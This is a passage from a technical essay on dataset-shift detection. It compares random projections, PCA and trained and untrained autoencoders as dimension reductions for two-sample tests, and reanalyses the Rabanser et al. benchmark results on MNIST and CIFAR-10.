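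They compare finding a shift in a single variable to finding a needle in a haystack, and state that such a shift must grow with the sample size to remain detectable. This appears to be a slip. In their setting, where K/D is constant and the variables are independent with equal variance, the projection keeps on average a fraction K/D of the shift's squared length, however many variables the shift affects. A shift in one variable can therefore shrink at any rate slower than N^(−1/4) and still be found. It is harder to find than a shift of the same size in every variable because its total length is √D times smaller.

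### Combining p-values by the Cauchy method

Simulating a threshold for thousands of projections is slow. Ouyang and colleagues use 50 projections and replace the plain average of the p-values by the average of

tan(π(0.5 − p)).

This transformation turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0 and a p-value of 0.001 into 318. Without a shift, the upper tail of the average of the transformed values is close to that of a standard Cauchy distribution, even though the p-values are dependent because they come from the same data. The test can therefore use a fixed threshold of 6.31 at the 5% level. If one projection gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other 49 give 0.5, the transformed values average 6.37, just enough for an alarm, whereas the plain average of the p-values would barely move from 0.5.

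The proof covers very high thresholds, which correspond to false-alarm rates close to zero, so the evidence for the 5% level comes from simulations. With Gaussian data, the combined test had false-alarm rates between 4.2% and 8.7%, while the test with a single projection stayed between 3.9% and 5.8%. With 2,000 repetitions, 8.7% is too far above 5% to be due to chance, although the paper describes both tests as well controlled. The highest rates occurred with 100 or 200 variables, and the approximation should improve as the number of variables grows.

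Ouyang and colleagues also drew random subsamples from 168 breast-cancer patients, 111 with a good prognosis and 57 with a poor one, and compared 2,905 genomic features. The table gives the share of 1,000 subsamples in which each test found a difference.

| Test | 20 and 15 patients | 50 and 30 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Single projection | 0.216 | 0.622 |
| 50 projections combined | 0.550 | 0.996 |
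| Bai and Saranadasa | 0.546 | 0.995 |

Combining several random projections recovered most of what a single one had lost. But Bai and Saranadasa's test, which is related to Chen and Qin's later test and also ignores correlation, did equally well without any projection. In simulations with 1,000 variables, the combined test did best on small samples when a fifth of the variables shifted and every pair was correlated. When correlations were short-range, the tests that ignore correlation did well.

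When every pair of variables was correlated and only five of the 1,000 shifted, a test based on the single largest difference performed best for samples of 50. Ouyang and colleagues therefore add a large amount to their statistic if any one variable differs strongly between the samples. This raised the power for such shifts, but with 15 observations per sample the false-alarm rate rose to between 10% and 21%. The problem would be smaller for a monitor that compares hundreds of inputs, since with 100 observations per sample the rate was close to that of the ordinary combined test.

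### Sparse projections and the pixels they never read

A dense projection multiplies every variable by K weights. To save time and memory, a sparse random projection (SRP) sets most weights to zero. The general rule draws each weight independently:

- +√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v)
- 0 with probability 1 − 1/v
- −√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v).

The parameter v sets the sparsity. Achlioptas proposed v = 3, which makes two thirds of the weights zero and the computation three times as fast. In *Very Sparse Random Projections* (2006), Li, Hastie and Church recommended v = √D, which speeds up the computation by a factor of √D "with little loss in accuracy".

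Rabanser and colleagues give the same rule but print v = 1/√D. They can't have used this value, because for CIFAR-10 it would make the probability of a nonzero weight, 1/v, about 55 and the probability of a zero negative. They probably meant v = √D. The slip may come from the documentation of *SparseRandomProjection* in the Python library scikit-learn, which defines the parameter as 1 divided by the density, the share of nonzero weights. A density of 1/√D then corresponds to a parameter of √D.

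If v = √D, a simple calculation shows how much of each image the projection ignores. A CIFAR-10 image has D = 3,072 colour values, so each weight is nonzero with probability 1/55.4, or 1.8%. The chance that a given colour value has zero weight in all 32 outputs is

(1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.56.

About 1,700 of the 3,072 values therefore have no effect on the code, so no test on the code can detect a change confined to them, however large the samples. The same calculation for MNIST shows that 31% of the 784 pixels have no effect.

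These figures were calculated, not obtained by inspecting the matrices in the experiments, and they apply to changes in a single colour value. At about 17% of pixel positions, the projection uses none of the three colour values. A mark covering 3 × 3 pixels changes 27 values, and the chance that the projection uses none of them is less than one in a million.

A random projection can preserve distances and still leave some values unread, because it preserves the size of a change in any one value only on average. When a single colour value changes, the squared length of the change after projection is zero with probability 0.56, 1.7 times the original with probability 0.33, and at least 3.5 times the original otherwise. The average is exactly the original squared length. Changes spread over many pixels come much closer to this average.

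A sparse projection can detect a change in one pixel only if at least one output depends on a changed value, which is a matter of chance. If one does, a test that examines outputs one at a time is more likely to find the change than it would be with a dense projection. Each sparse output depends on only about 55 values. If the values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a change of one standard deviation in one of them moves an output that depends on it by about 0.13 standard deviations. The same change moves a typical output of a dense projection, which depends on all 3,072 values, by 0.018.

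Srivastava and colleagues compared dense projections with a sparse design that uses every variable exactly once. They shuffled the variables, divided them into K blocks and formed one weighted sum per block. With 200 independent variables of equal variance, two of which shifted, the averaged test had a power of 0.49 with this design and 0.61 with dense projections. With 1,000 variables, ten of which shifted, the two designs had about equal power. The sparse design probably did worse in the first case because the surviving signal varies more between sparse draws when it depends on the weights of only one or two variables.

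Unread variables are easy to avoid. With Achlioptas's v = 3, the chance that all 32 outputs give zero weight to a given variable is about two in a million. A newer construction by Kane and Nelson, which Mackenzie calls the contemporary standard, gives every variable a fixed number of nonzero weights. An operator can also check a sparse matrix for columns of zeros before using it, since the check uses neither sample.

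### Fixing the draw before seeing the data

The guarantee on false alarms requires R to be independent of both samples. An operator who chose R after seeing the data could project onto the direction between the two sample means, which would make almost any two samples look different. Redrawing R until the test raises an alarm is a milder form of the same mistake, and with ten independent draws at 5% each, the false-alarm rate can reach 40%. Averaged and Cauchy-combined tests also use many draws, but their thresholds account for this.

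The operator should therefore draw the matrix, or at least record the seed of the random number generator, before comparing the samples. Using the same matrix for every new sample makes the results comparable over time, but a shift that the matrix nearly hides this month will still be nearly hidden next month. Drawing a new matrix for each sample also keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, as long as the operator draws it without looking at the data, and gives the test another chance to find a persistent shift. But the test statistic then changes from month to month even if the inputs don't, which makes a gradual trend harder to see.

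## The case for autoencoders, trained and untrained

PCA and random projections compute only weighted sums of the pixels, but an autoencoder can compute more complicated functions of an image. Below, φ(x) is the encoder's code for an image x, and ψ(φ(x)) is the image the decoder rebuilds from that code.

### The network and its training

Rabanser and colleagues used an encoder with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which outputs a 32-number code. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, using the same weights at every position. An activation function then transforms the result. The most common one is the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer.

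Frouros' *MNIST dataset*, the tutorial described earlier, uses a similar encoder. Its three convolutional layers turn the 784 pixels into 14 × 14 positions with 8 values each, then 7 × 7 with 16, then 3 × 3 with 32. Two fully connected layers reduce these 288 values to 128 and then to 5.

Training starts from random weights and repeats four steps:

1. Encode a batch of training images (128 at a time in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments).
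2. Decode the codes.
3. Compute the squared error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² and average it over the batch.
4. Adjust the weights of both parts slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

Rabanser and colleagues trained the autoencoder for up to 200 passes through the training images, with early stopping. Like fitting PCA, this training does not take distribution shift into account.

### A linear autoencoder finds the PCA subspace

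Without activation functions, the encoder is a K × D matrix B and the decoder a D × K matrix A. For centred inputs, training minimizes the sum of ‖x − ABx‖². Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that the result is the subspace of the K leading principal components. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Whatever the code, the decoder can only produce images in the K-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of A. The best encoder picks the point of that subspace nearest to x, so AB is the orthogonal projection onto it.
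2. The remaining error is the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace.
3. The K leading components span the subspace with the most variance, so they give the smallest error.

Baldi and Hornik also proved that there is no other local minimum, because at every other point where the gradient is zero, some small change of the weights lowers the error. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that linear networks of any depth and width have no local minimum worse than the global one, so extra linear layers don't lead to a different solution. Linear convolutional layers can't rebuild images better than PCA either, because convolution is also a linear operation. An autoencoder can do so only if its activation functions are nonlinear. Convolution instead adds the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same patterns recur across the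 image.

The subspace is the same as for PCA, but the codes usually aren't. If M is any invertible K × K matrix, replacing B with MB and A with AM⁻¹ leaves the rebuilt images unchanged. The code of a linear autoencoder is therefore the vector of PCA scores multiplied by some M, which Baldi and Hornik expected to look rather random. Hotelling's test gives the same result for every M, but the KS test with Bonferroni correction does not. In the 100-direction example, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations along one leading component created a gap of 0.236 between the cumulative distributions of its score, above the threshold of 0.173. If M is a rotation that spreads this component evenly over all ten code dimensions, each dimension moves by only 0.19 standard deviations and the gap shrinks to 0.076. The KS test would then usually miss this shift, though it usually finds it on the PCA scores. Mixing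 the components can make other shifts easier to detect.

### What a trained code can follow

Real images often vary along curves. When a digit rotates, one number, the angle, describes the change, but the pixel values follow a curved path that no straight line fits closely.

In an invented example, each input is a pair (t, t²), where t has a standard normal distribution, so the inputs lie on a parabola. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 2, so PCA with K = 1 keeps t² and discards t. A nonlinear autoencoder with a one-number code can store t and rebuild both coordinates exactly. If the mean of t moves by 0.3, the mean of the autoencoder's code moves by 0.3 standard deviations, but the mean of the PCA code moves by only 0.064. A test that compares means would need about 22 times as many inputs to detect the shift with PCA as with the autoencoder.

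An autoencoder reconstructs real digits much more accurately than PCA does. After 20 passes through its training data, the Frouros autoencoder had a validation loss of 0.027 per pixel with a code of five numbers. Five principal components hold about a third of the pixel variance in MNIST, which would leave an error of about 0.045. The autoencoder leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 67% for PCA. Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily give more power to detect a shift, because the shift may lie in the unexplained part.

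Frouros also adds a penalty on the gradient of the encoding with respect to the image, to keep the network from copying its input. As written, the program computes this penalty without tracking how it depends on the weights, so it raises the reported loss but doesn't affect the gradient used in training. A working penalty would be an odd choice for a drift detector, since it would favor encodings that barely respond to small changes in the image.

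### What training discards

Squared error adds up over pixels, so a small object contributes little. Suppose a chest X-ray has 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels differs from its surroundings by 0.2. Leaving out the lesion adds 100 × 0.2², or 4, to the squared error. A barely visible brightness error of 0.02 across the whole image adds about 20. If only one training image in 100 has such a lesion, correcting the brightness error lowers the average error about 500 times as much as reproducing the lesion. A code of 32 numbers may therefore contain almost nothing about lesions, even if they matter most to the doctors. If lesions become more common after deployment, the codes may hardly change.

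Fine texture and sensor noise are hard to keep for a different reason. They can add up to a large error, but storing them takes many numbers because one pixel's value is a poor predictor of another's. A short code can't hold them, so training can't reduce this part of the error. A change in the noise level may therefore be hard to detect in the code, as it may be in the leading principal components.

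Training also leaves open how the encoder treats inputs unlike any in the training data. In the parabola example, an encoder that simply reads the first coordinate achieves zero error. So does an encoder that computes

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁²),

because the term in brackets is zero for every training input. Now suppose that x₂ rises by 1 in all new inputs. The output of the first encoder stays the same, and no test on its codes can find the shift. The output of the second moves by a full standard deviation. Both autoencoders fit the old data perfectly, so the operator can't tell from the training error which one is better for monitoring. In a real network, the architecture and the initial weights help to decide how the code responds to such inputs.

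### Testing the code or the reconstruction error

An operator with a trained autoencoder can also test the reconstruction error, which for a linear autoencoder is simply the PCA residual.

Several drift detectors for data streams use autoencoders. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes one that trains an autoencoder for time series on historical data and compares the old and new reconstruction errors with a Kolmogorov test. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) proposes a detector that repeats a one-sided t-test 15 times, with a sample size of 30. It stores only one number for each reference input, which saves memory when inputs have many dimensions.

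In the parabola example, testing the code and testing the reconstruction error find different shifts. When x₂ rises by 1 and the encoder reads only x₁, the code doesn't change, but the squared reconstruction error rises from 0 to 1 for every input. When the mean of t moves, the new inputs still lie on the parabola, so the error stays at zero and only the code can be used to detect the shift. More generally, the code is suited to detecting changes in how often familiar kinds of input occur, while the reconstruction error is suited to detecting inputs the decoder can't produce.

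When the mix of patients changes, a test on the code can have much more power than a test on the average reconstruction error. Suppose two equally common groups have average errors of 20 and 22, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group, and one code dimension separates the groups by four within-group standard deviations. If the share of one group rises from 50% to 70%, the average error shifts by 0.08 overall standard deviations and the average of the code dimension by 0.36. The test on the error would need about 21 times as many inputs to reach the same power.

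Reconstruction error can also fall after a shift. If a clinic begins to send more scans that are easy to reconstruct, a two-sided test such as the KS test can detect the drop, but a one-sided test for an increase can't. As with PCA, the reference sample has to consist of images that the network didn't see in training, or the test may raise false alarms.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the network rebuilds well

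Using reconstruction error relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are harder to reconstruct. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this assumption can fail badly. They prove that PCA and linear autoencoders have zero reconstruction error on some inputs arbitrarily far from all training data, because they perfectly reconstruct any point in the retained subspace.

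Networks with rectifiers can have low reconstruction error well outside the training data. A rectifier is linear on either side of zero. Far enough out in a given direction, no more rectifiers switch on or off, so the whole network becomes linear there. In experiments with 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution and a one-number code, Bouman and Heskes found a region well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Networks with sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, did better far from the data. But when the training data formed two clusters, these networks had low error in the gap between the clusters.

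The same paper describes a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code, trained on MNIST images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. Decoding the point (−4.2, −5.2), which lies outside the region of the training images' codes, produced an image unlike any of the three digits. The network reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, while the smallest error for any training image was 8.47. The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, but a mean can't exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so these figures are probably sums over the 784 pixels. With the digits 0 and 1, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, while the smallest error for a real digit was 1.61.

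A two-number code is far too short for a network to learn to copy any input, so copying, which some researchers had used to explain such failures, can't be the cause here.

Bouman and Heskes built these images by decoding chosen codes. The decoder can produce them by construction, so a low reconstruction error is less surprising than it would be for a photograph of something new. The experiment shows that blind spots exist, but it doesn't measure how often natural anomalies fall into them. The paper does cite several earlier studies in which autoencoders reconstructed real anomalies well.

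The far-off images are less of a problem for a two-sample test on the codes, because their codes are unusual too. A new sample full of images like the one at (−4.2, −5.2) would have a very different distribution of codes. The blend of 0 and 1 is harder to detect because its code lies where the two classes meet. Many such images would still change how often codes occur in that area, but a few would not stand out.

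Whether the failures appeared also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and in some cases a region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. An operator who finds no blind spot in one trained network has therefore learned little about whether the next training run will produce one. Bouman and Heskes suggest searching for blind spots directly, by generating images from the code space and looking for low errors far from the training data.

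### Leaving the encoder untrained

An untrained autoencoder avoids some of these problems. It needs no training images, so the operator can use all the available data as the reference sample. Its weights don't depend on which features were common or rare in the past, so it has not learned to leave out small lesions. But a decoder with random weights can't reconstruct the image, so the reconstruction error isn't useful and the operator can only test the encoder's output.

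If the last layer of an untrained encoder has no activation function, it is a dense random projection of the values from the convolutional layers. What holds for random projections of pixels therefore holds for projections of these values. The code still favours whatever varies most, which for many images is overall brightness. It also loses information, even though the encoder has not learned to ignore anything. With 32 outputs, an untrained encoder discards as many directions around each image as a trained one, but its random weights determine which ones.

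An untrained convolutional encoder differs from an ordinary random projection in its convolutional layers. In the Frouros architecture, the filters cover 3 × 3 positions and move two positions at a time, so they overlap and every pixel enters at least one weighted sum. A very sparse random projection, by contrast, can omit more than half of the colour values. The convolutional layers also respond to relations between neighbouring pixels. If someone shuffled the pixels of all images in the same way, PCA and dense random projections would detect shifts exactly as well as before, but a convolutional encoder would not, because its filters would no longer cover neighbouring parts of the picture.

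#### How a rectifier turns spread into a mean

Suppose that a filter's output z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The rectifier replaces z with max(0, z), whose mean is

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

If the variance of z doubles, σ grows by a factor of √2, so the mean of the rectified output rises by 41%. The mean of z remains zero, so a linear encoder would pass on only the change in spread.

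Rectifying a single filter output doesn't make the shift easier to find with a KS test, because the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is 0.083 both before and after the rectifier. The gain comes from the next layer, which adds many rectified outputs. Suppose the last layer sums many independent rectified outputs, with random weights that average zero, into each of 32 code dimensions. When the variance of every z doubles, the mean of a code dimension moves by a random amount, typically about 0.28 of its old standard deviation. The largest of the 32 movements is usually about 0.65, which gives a gap of about 0.25. With 200 inputs per sample, the Bonferroni threshold for 32 tests is 0.19, so the test would probably detect the shift. Without rectifiers, the gap would stay at 0.083 in every dimension, and the threshold would not fall to 0.083 until each sample had about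 1,000 inputs.

Real filter outputs are correlated, largely through overall brightness. This increases the spread of the code and makes the movement relatively smaller.

The effect of added noise shows how convolution and rectifiers work together. If two neighbouring pixels have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, adding independent noise of variance 0.1 to each raises the output variance of a filter that sums them from 3.8 to 4.0, so its mean rectified output grows by less than 3%. The same noise doubles the output variance of a filter that subtracts one pixel from the other, from 0.2 to 0.4, so its mean rectified output grows by 41%. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so it has the opposite effect.

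A random filter usually does something between adding and subtracting the two pixels. With Gaussian weights, the output variance of about 15% of two-pixel filters would rise by at least half in this example. A layer of eight random filters would include at least one of these with probability 0.73. But their outputs are small compared with those of filters that respond to brightness, so their effect may be lost in later layers.

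This depends on z being centred near zero. If its mean is two standard deviations above zero, the rectifier lets almost every value through unchanged, and doubling the variance raises the rectifier's mean output by only 2%. Pixel values between 0 and 1 are never negative, so for many random filters the mean of z is well away from zero. Subtracting the average pixel value first brings it closer to zero.

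### Random Fourier features

There is little theory for untrained encoders, but a related random nonlinear map, random Fourier features, is easier to analyse. It speeds up the MMD test. A Gaussian kernel can be written as an average over random frequency vectors ω:

k(x, y) = E[cos(ωᵀ(x − y))].

An operator can draw R frequencies ω and replace each input x with the 2R numbers cos(ωᵀx) and sin(ωᵀx), scaled by 1/√R. The squared distance between the two samples' average features then approximates squared MMD, and the computation grows linearly with the number of inputs rather than quadratically.

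Choi and Kim proved that for any fixed number of features R, there are pairs of different distributions for which the power of this test stays close to the false-alarm rate, even with unlimited data. For example, with a single frequency ω = 1 in one dimension, adding 2π to every input leaves the sine and the cosine unchanged. A second random frequency would detect this shift, but other distributions differ only at frequencies that a small random draw is likely to miss. If R grows with the sample size, however slowly, the power against any fixed shift tends to 1.

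Choi and Kim proved that a constant number of features achieves the same rate of detection as the full MMD test when both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance and only the mean shifts. The constant depends on the dimension, the covariance matrix and the kernel's bandwidth.

The simulations compared 10, 200 and 1,000 features, mostly with 1,000 inputs per sample. Power rose with the number of features, approaching that of the full test. It matched the full test with 200 features in every setting except the high-dimensional Gaussian one, which required 1,000. In one experiment, the reference sample contained only even digits from MNIST, and the new sample had some odd digits mixed in. With the number of features fixed, the test had less power on the original 784-pixel images than on images reduced to 49 pixels. For samples of 500 one-dimensional inputs, computing the statistic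 took 0.041 seconds with the full test and 0.0017 seconds with 200 features.

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features*, applied the idea to a kernel test that also accounts for the covariance of the features, much as Hotelling's test does for ordinary variables. They report only a small drop in power compared with the exact test.

These results support the idea that random nonlinear features can preserve many shifts, and that more features preserve more shifts. They don't carry over directly to an untrained encoder. Random Fourier features approximate a known kernel, and as their number grows without limit, they distinguish all distributions. An untrained convolutional encoder has no such guarantee. Widening its last layer doesn't provide one, because the extra outputs are weighted sums of the same hidden values and add nothing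 once there are as many outputs as hidden values.

A 32-dimensional code also isn't equivalent to 32 Fourier features, because the Fourier test uses only the average of each feature, whereas a KS or MMD test on a code compares whole distributions. Choi and Kim's results therefore don't show that 32 dimensions are too few for a code. Their features also ignore how pixels are arranged, and making use of that arrangement is one of the main reasons to choose a convolutional encoder.

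### Architecture, input scale and seed

The term "untrained autoencoder" covers many methods, because the filter size, the step between filter positions and the activation function all affect which details reach the code. With rectifiers and no constant terms (biases), multiplying all pixels by 255 multiplies the code by 255, which doesn't change the result of a KS test or of MMD with a bandwidth set from the median distance. With biases, the pixel scale matters, because the biases are large compared with pixel values between 0 and 1 but negligible compared with values up to 255.

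With an activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, the encoder's behavior depends on the scale of its input even without biases. For small inputs the function is nearly linear, so the encoder behaves much like a linear random projection. For large inputs the function saturates, and most outputs are close to −1 or 1 whatever the image. Multiplying the initial weights by a constant has the same effect in the first layer as multiplying the pixels by the same constant.

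The Frouros encoder includes batch normalization, which during training normalizes each batch using that batch's own mean and standard deviation. If the layer continues to do this during monitoring, it can remove the shift that the test is meant to find, so the operator has to switch it to the mean and variance stored from training. In a typical untrained network, these are still at their starting values of 0 and 1, so the layer does almost nothing.

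An autoencoder's initial weights depend on the random seed. As with random projections, one draw may preserve a shift that another nearly hides. Training makes the features that strongly affect reconstruction error less dependent on the seed, but not necessarily the encoder's response to unfamiliar inputs. Rabanser and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits of the data, but they don't report how the results vary with the encoder's initial weights, or specify the activation function or the distribution of those weights. Their scores for the untrained encoder therefore apply to a particular design, and another network with the same number of layers could do better or worse.

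For a trained autoencoder, the validation error shows whether training worked, though it doesn't measure the test's power. An untrained encoder has no equivalent, but an operator can check on spare data that none of its outputs is constant. A constant output can't reveal a shift but still makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter. Beyond that, the operator has to simulate shifts and repeat the test with several seeds, all drawn before looking at the new sample.

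## What the side-by-side comparisons found

Calculations can show which shifts a reduction preserves, and benchmarks measure how often it finds a shift in actual images. The historical starting point is the benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, in the version presented at NeurIPS 2019. It ran the same tests on the same shifts with all four reductions and with the raw pixels, though its images are tiny.

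### The design of the benchmark

The benchmark uses MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, Rabanser and colleagues kept 20,000 images that they hadn't used to fit the reductions, and split them at random into 10,000 reference images and 10,000 new ones. They reduced every image to 32 numbers. They changed the new images in one of ten ways:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (three shifts), presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 255
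- random combinations of rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths (three shifts), from settings of 10 degrees, 5% and 10% up to 90 degrees, 40% and 40%
- adversarial changes, which alter the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases a classifier's error
- a missing class, made by removing some or all of the images in one of the ten classes
- a missing class together with medium rotation, translation and zoom in half of the images
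- images from a single class only, some of them with medium rotation, translation and zoom.

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. For a missing class, they removed that percentage of the class. They repeated the tests on five random splits, using 10 to 10,000 new images (at most 1,000 for MMD). Ten shifts, two datasets, three percentages and five splits make 300 tests. The detection rates in the next two tables are the percentages of such tests that reported a shift at a 5% false-alarm rate.

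### Results with separate KS tests

The first table is for KS tests with Bonferroni correction. The columns give the number of new images.

| Input to the test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3 | 26 | 36 | 41 | 54 | 72 |
| PCA | 11 | 30 | 36 | 41 | 54 | 63 |
| SRP | 15 | 23 | 27 | 34 | 55 | 68 |
| Trained autoencoder | 18 | 31 | 38 | 43 | 55 | 69 |
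| Untrained autoencoder | 12 | 27 | 33 | 41 | 56 | 77 |

The class probabilities from a trained image classifier did better than all five at every sample size, reaching 79% with 10,000 images.

With 50 to 200 images, the reductions fitted to data did better than their random counterparts. PCA beat SRP, and the trained autoencoder beat the untrained one. With 1,000 images, the choice of reduction made almost no difference, and all five rates were within two points of each other. With 10,000 images, SRP beat PCA and the untrained autoencoder beat the trained one. One possible reason is that fitted reductions concentrate on the variation that dominates the training images, so changes in that variation are detectable with few images. Random reductions would keep a little of every kind of variation, so a shift would leave a weak trace that takes more data to detect.

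PCA gained the least from the increase to 10,000 images. Its detection rate rose by nine points, compared with 18 for raw pixels and 21 for the untrained autoencoder. PCA may have erased some shifts completely, in which case more data would not help detect them. It may instead have left a signal in the codes that was too weak to detect even with 10,000 images. The detection rates are consistent with both explanations.

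Noise on MNIST is one shift that could produce this gap. Some pixels near the border are black in every training image, so PCA gives them no weight. If noise affects 10% of the new images, about half of those get a value above zero at such a pixel. The cumulative fractions for that pixel then differ by 0.05, however weak the noise is, as long as the values aren't rounded. With 10,000 images in each sample, a KS test on all 784 raw pixels needs a difference of about 0.032, so it should detect the shift. The 45 tests with noise on MNIST make up 15% of the total, and PCA was only nine points behind the raw pixels, so such pixels could explain the whole gap, although Rabanser and colleagues didn't test this.

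At the other end of the table, tests on raw pixels almost never detected a shift with ten images, probably because of the Bonferroni correction. If the reference sample also has ten images, the smallest p-value an exact KS test can give is about 0.00001, which requires every value in one sample to exceed every value in the other. The corrected threshold for raw pixels is so strict that at least one pixel would have to show this complete separation, which corresponds to a KS statistic of 1. For a 32-number code, a statistic of 0.9 is enough.

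This disadvantage faded quickly. With 20 images, raw pixels and PCA both had a detection rate of 15%, and they stayed within a few percentage points of each other up to 1,000 images. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence that PCA makes separate KS tests more powerful, except in very small samples. SRP did worse than raw pixels between 50 and 500 images. That agrees with the calculation for 100 directions, in which a random projection spread each shift thinly over coordinates that KS tests examine one at a time.

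### Results with MMD

Compression helped more when the test was MMD, as this table shows.

| Input to the test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 14 | 22 | 28 | 32 | 55 |
| PCA | 15 | 33 | 38 | 40 | 55 |
| SRP | 12 | 23 | 31 | 31 | 54 |
| Trained autoencoder | 18 | 37 | 38 | 45 | 59 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 20 | 40 | 43 | 45 | 61 |

PCA was about ten points ahead of raw pixels with 50 and 100 images, but the two did equally well with 1,000. The autoencoders kept a lead of four to six points. SRP stayed within three points of raw pixels throughout, as expected if the projection roughly preserved distances.

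PCA's early advantage fits the argument that MMD loses power in high dimensions, but the size of that effect is hard to predict here. PCA cut CIFAR-10 from 3,072 dimensions to 32, but those components hold about 80% of the variance, so distances between codes are similar to distances between images. The effective dimension, introduced earlier with random projections, falls by only about a third. To isolate the effect of dimension, Rabanser and colleagues would have had to vary K while keeping the shift equally visible in the codes.

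The width of the kernel may also have affected the comparison. The formula in the paper is

exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ),

with σ set to the median distance between points. The usual rule divides by the square of that distance. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, the result depends on the scale of the codes. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical distance is just under 20, so a typical pair would have a similarity of less than one in ten million. The test would then rely almost entirely on the few pairs of images that are unusually close. An encoder whose outputs happened to be small would get a much wider kernel, and part of its advantage could come from that. The formula may simply contain a misprint, in which case this concern disappears.

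The untrained autoencoder's lead over the trained one is too small to mean much. It was five percentage points with 100 images, zero with 200 and two with 1,000. The paper's figures for the untrained autoencoder with 100 images are also inconsistent. The overall rate is 43%, but the rates for the ten separate shifts average 39%, and the rates for the three percentages of affected images average 40%. If the lower figures are right, it was barely ahead of PCA and the trained autoencoder, both at 38%. With 1,000 images, all three figures are 61%.

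The ranking also depended on the test. With 100 images, raw pixels were three points ahead of the untrained autoencoder in KS tests but 15 points behind it with MMD. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as a joint test, despite the correction for multiple testing. On raw pixels, the separate tests did better with between 50 and 200 images, perhaps because a strong change in one pixel is easy to detect in a test of that pixel but adds little to the distance between whole images.

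### Results for separate shifts

Averages over ten shifts can hide large differences between shifts. Rabanser and colleagues report detection rates by shift only for the input that did best with each test. The only one of the four reductions this includes is the untrained autoencoder, which was the best input for MMD. The table shows its rates with 100 and 1,000 new images, as percentages of 30 tests.

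| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3 | 7 |
| Medium noise | 3 | 30 |
| Strong noise | 70 | 100 |
| Small rotation, translation and zoom | 30 | 63 |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 40 | 70 |
| Large rotation, translation and zoom | 47 | 87 |
| Adversarial changes | 27 | 40 |
| Missing class | 13 | 30 |
| Missing class with medium rotation, translation and zoom | 53 | 87 |
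| One class only, with medium rotation, translation and zoom | 100 | 100 |

Detection rates for weak noise are no higher than expected from false alarms. With 1,000 images, the detection rate averages 46% over the three noise shifts and 81% over the five shifts that involve rotation, translation and zoom. Those five are half of the benchmark, so an operator who mainly expects changes in noise, or in how common each class is, shouldn't expect the overall rate of 61%.

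A detection rate can be low because the shift is too small for the sample size, even when the reduction is good. Removing a tenth of one class lowers its share of the images from 10% to 9.1%. The cumulative fractions in any code can then differ by at most 0.9 percentage points, even if the code identifies the class perfectly. KS tests on 32 dimensions need a gap of about 2.7 points with 10,000 images in each sample, so they would usually miss this shift whatever the reduction. Removing half of the class can produce a gap of up to 4.7 points. The tests could detect that with 10,000 images per sample, but usually not with 1,000, because they would then need a gap of 8.5 points.

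The earlier calculations predict that PCA does much worse than random projections at detecting noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 adds a variance of 10,000 along every direction. CIFAR-10 pixels have a variance of about 4,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the noise more than triples the average variance along a random direction. The 32 leading components have an average variance of about 300,000, which the noise raises by only about 3%. Clipping pixel values to the valid range would make the difference between the methods smaller, because with noise this strong, clipping also lowers the image's contrast, which PCA can detect.

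The tables in the paper don't show whether this happened. For the other reductions, Rabanser and colleagues present the results for each shift as plots of p-values averaged over the five splits. These averages are hard to turn into detection rates. If four splits give a p-value of 0.001 and the fifth gives 0.5, the mean is 0.10, which looks like a missed shift even though four of the five tests detected it. For medium rotation, translation and zoom on MNIST, the paper reports that most methods detected the shift.

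Detection also depended heavily on the share of affected images. With 1,000 images, the untrained autoencoder found 44% of the shifts that affected a tenth of the images and 78% of those that affected all of them. The paper also groups the shifts into small, medium and large, with detection rates of 33%, 44% and 93%. The higher rates don't come from strength alone, because the groups contain different kinds of change. A missing class always counts as small, adversarial changes as medium, and both combined shifts as large.

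One further experiment used a shift that was not simulated. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. Photographs from angles between 0 and 175 degrees served as the reference sample, and those from 180 to 355 degrees as the new sample. The pipeline detected a shift between these samples, but none when all angles were mixed at random. The classifier's accuracy did not fall, so the detected shift was harmless.

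### How firm the ranking is

If the 300 outcomes behind each overall rate were independent, the standard error of each rate would be at most 2.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two rates would be at most about 4 points. The 14-point gap between the untrained autoencoder and PCA at 10,000 images is well above that. The 1-point gap between the trained autoencoder and SRP is below it, and the 5-point gap between the untrained autoencoder and raw pixels is borderline.

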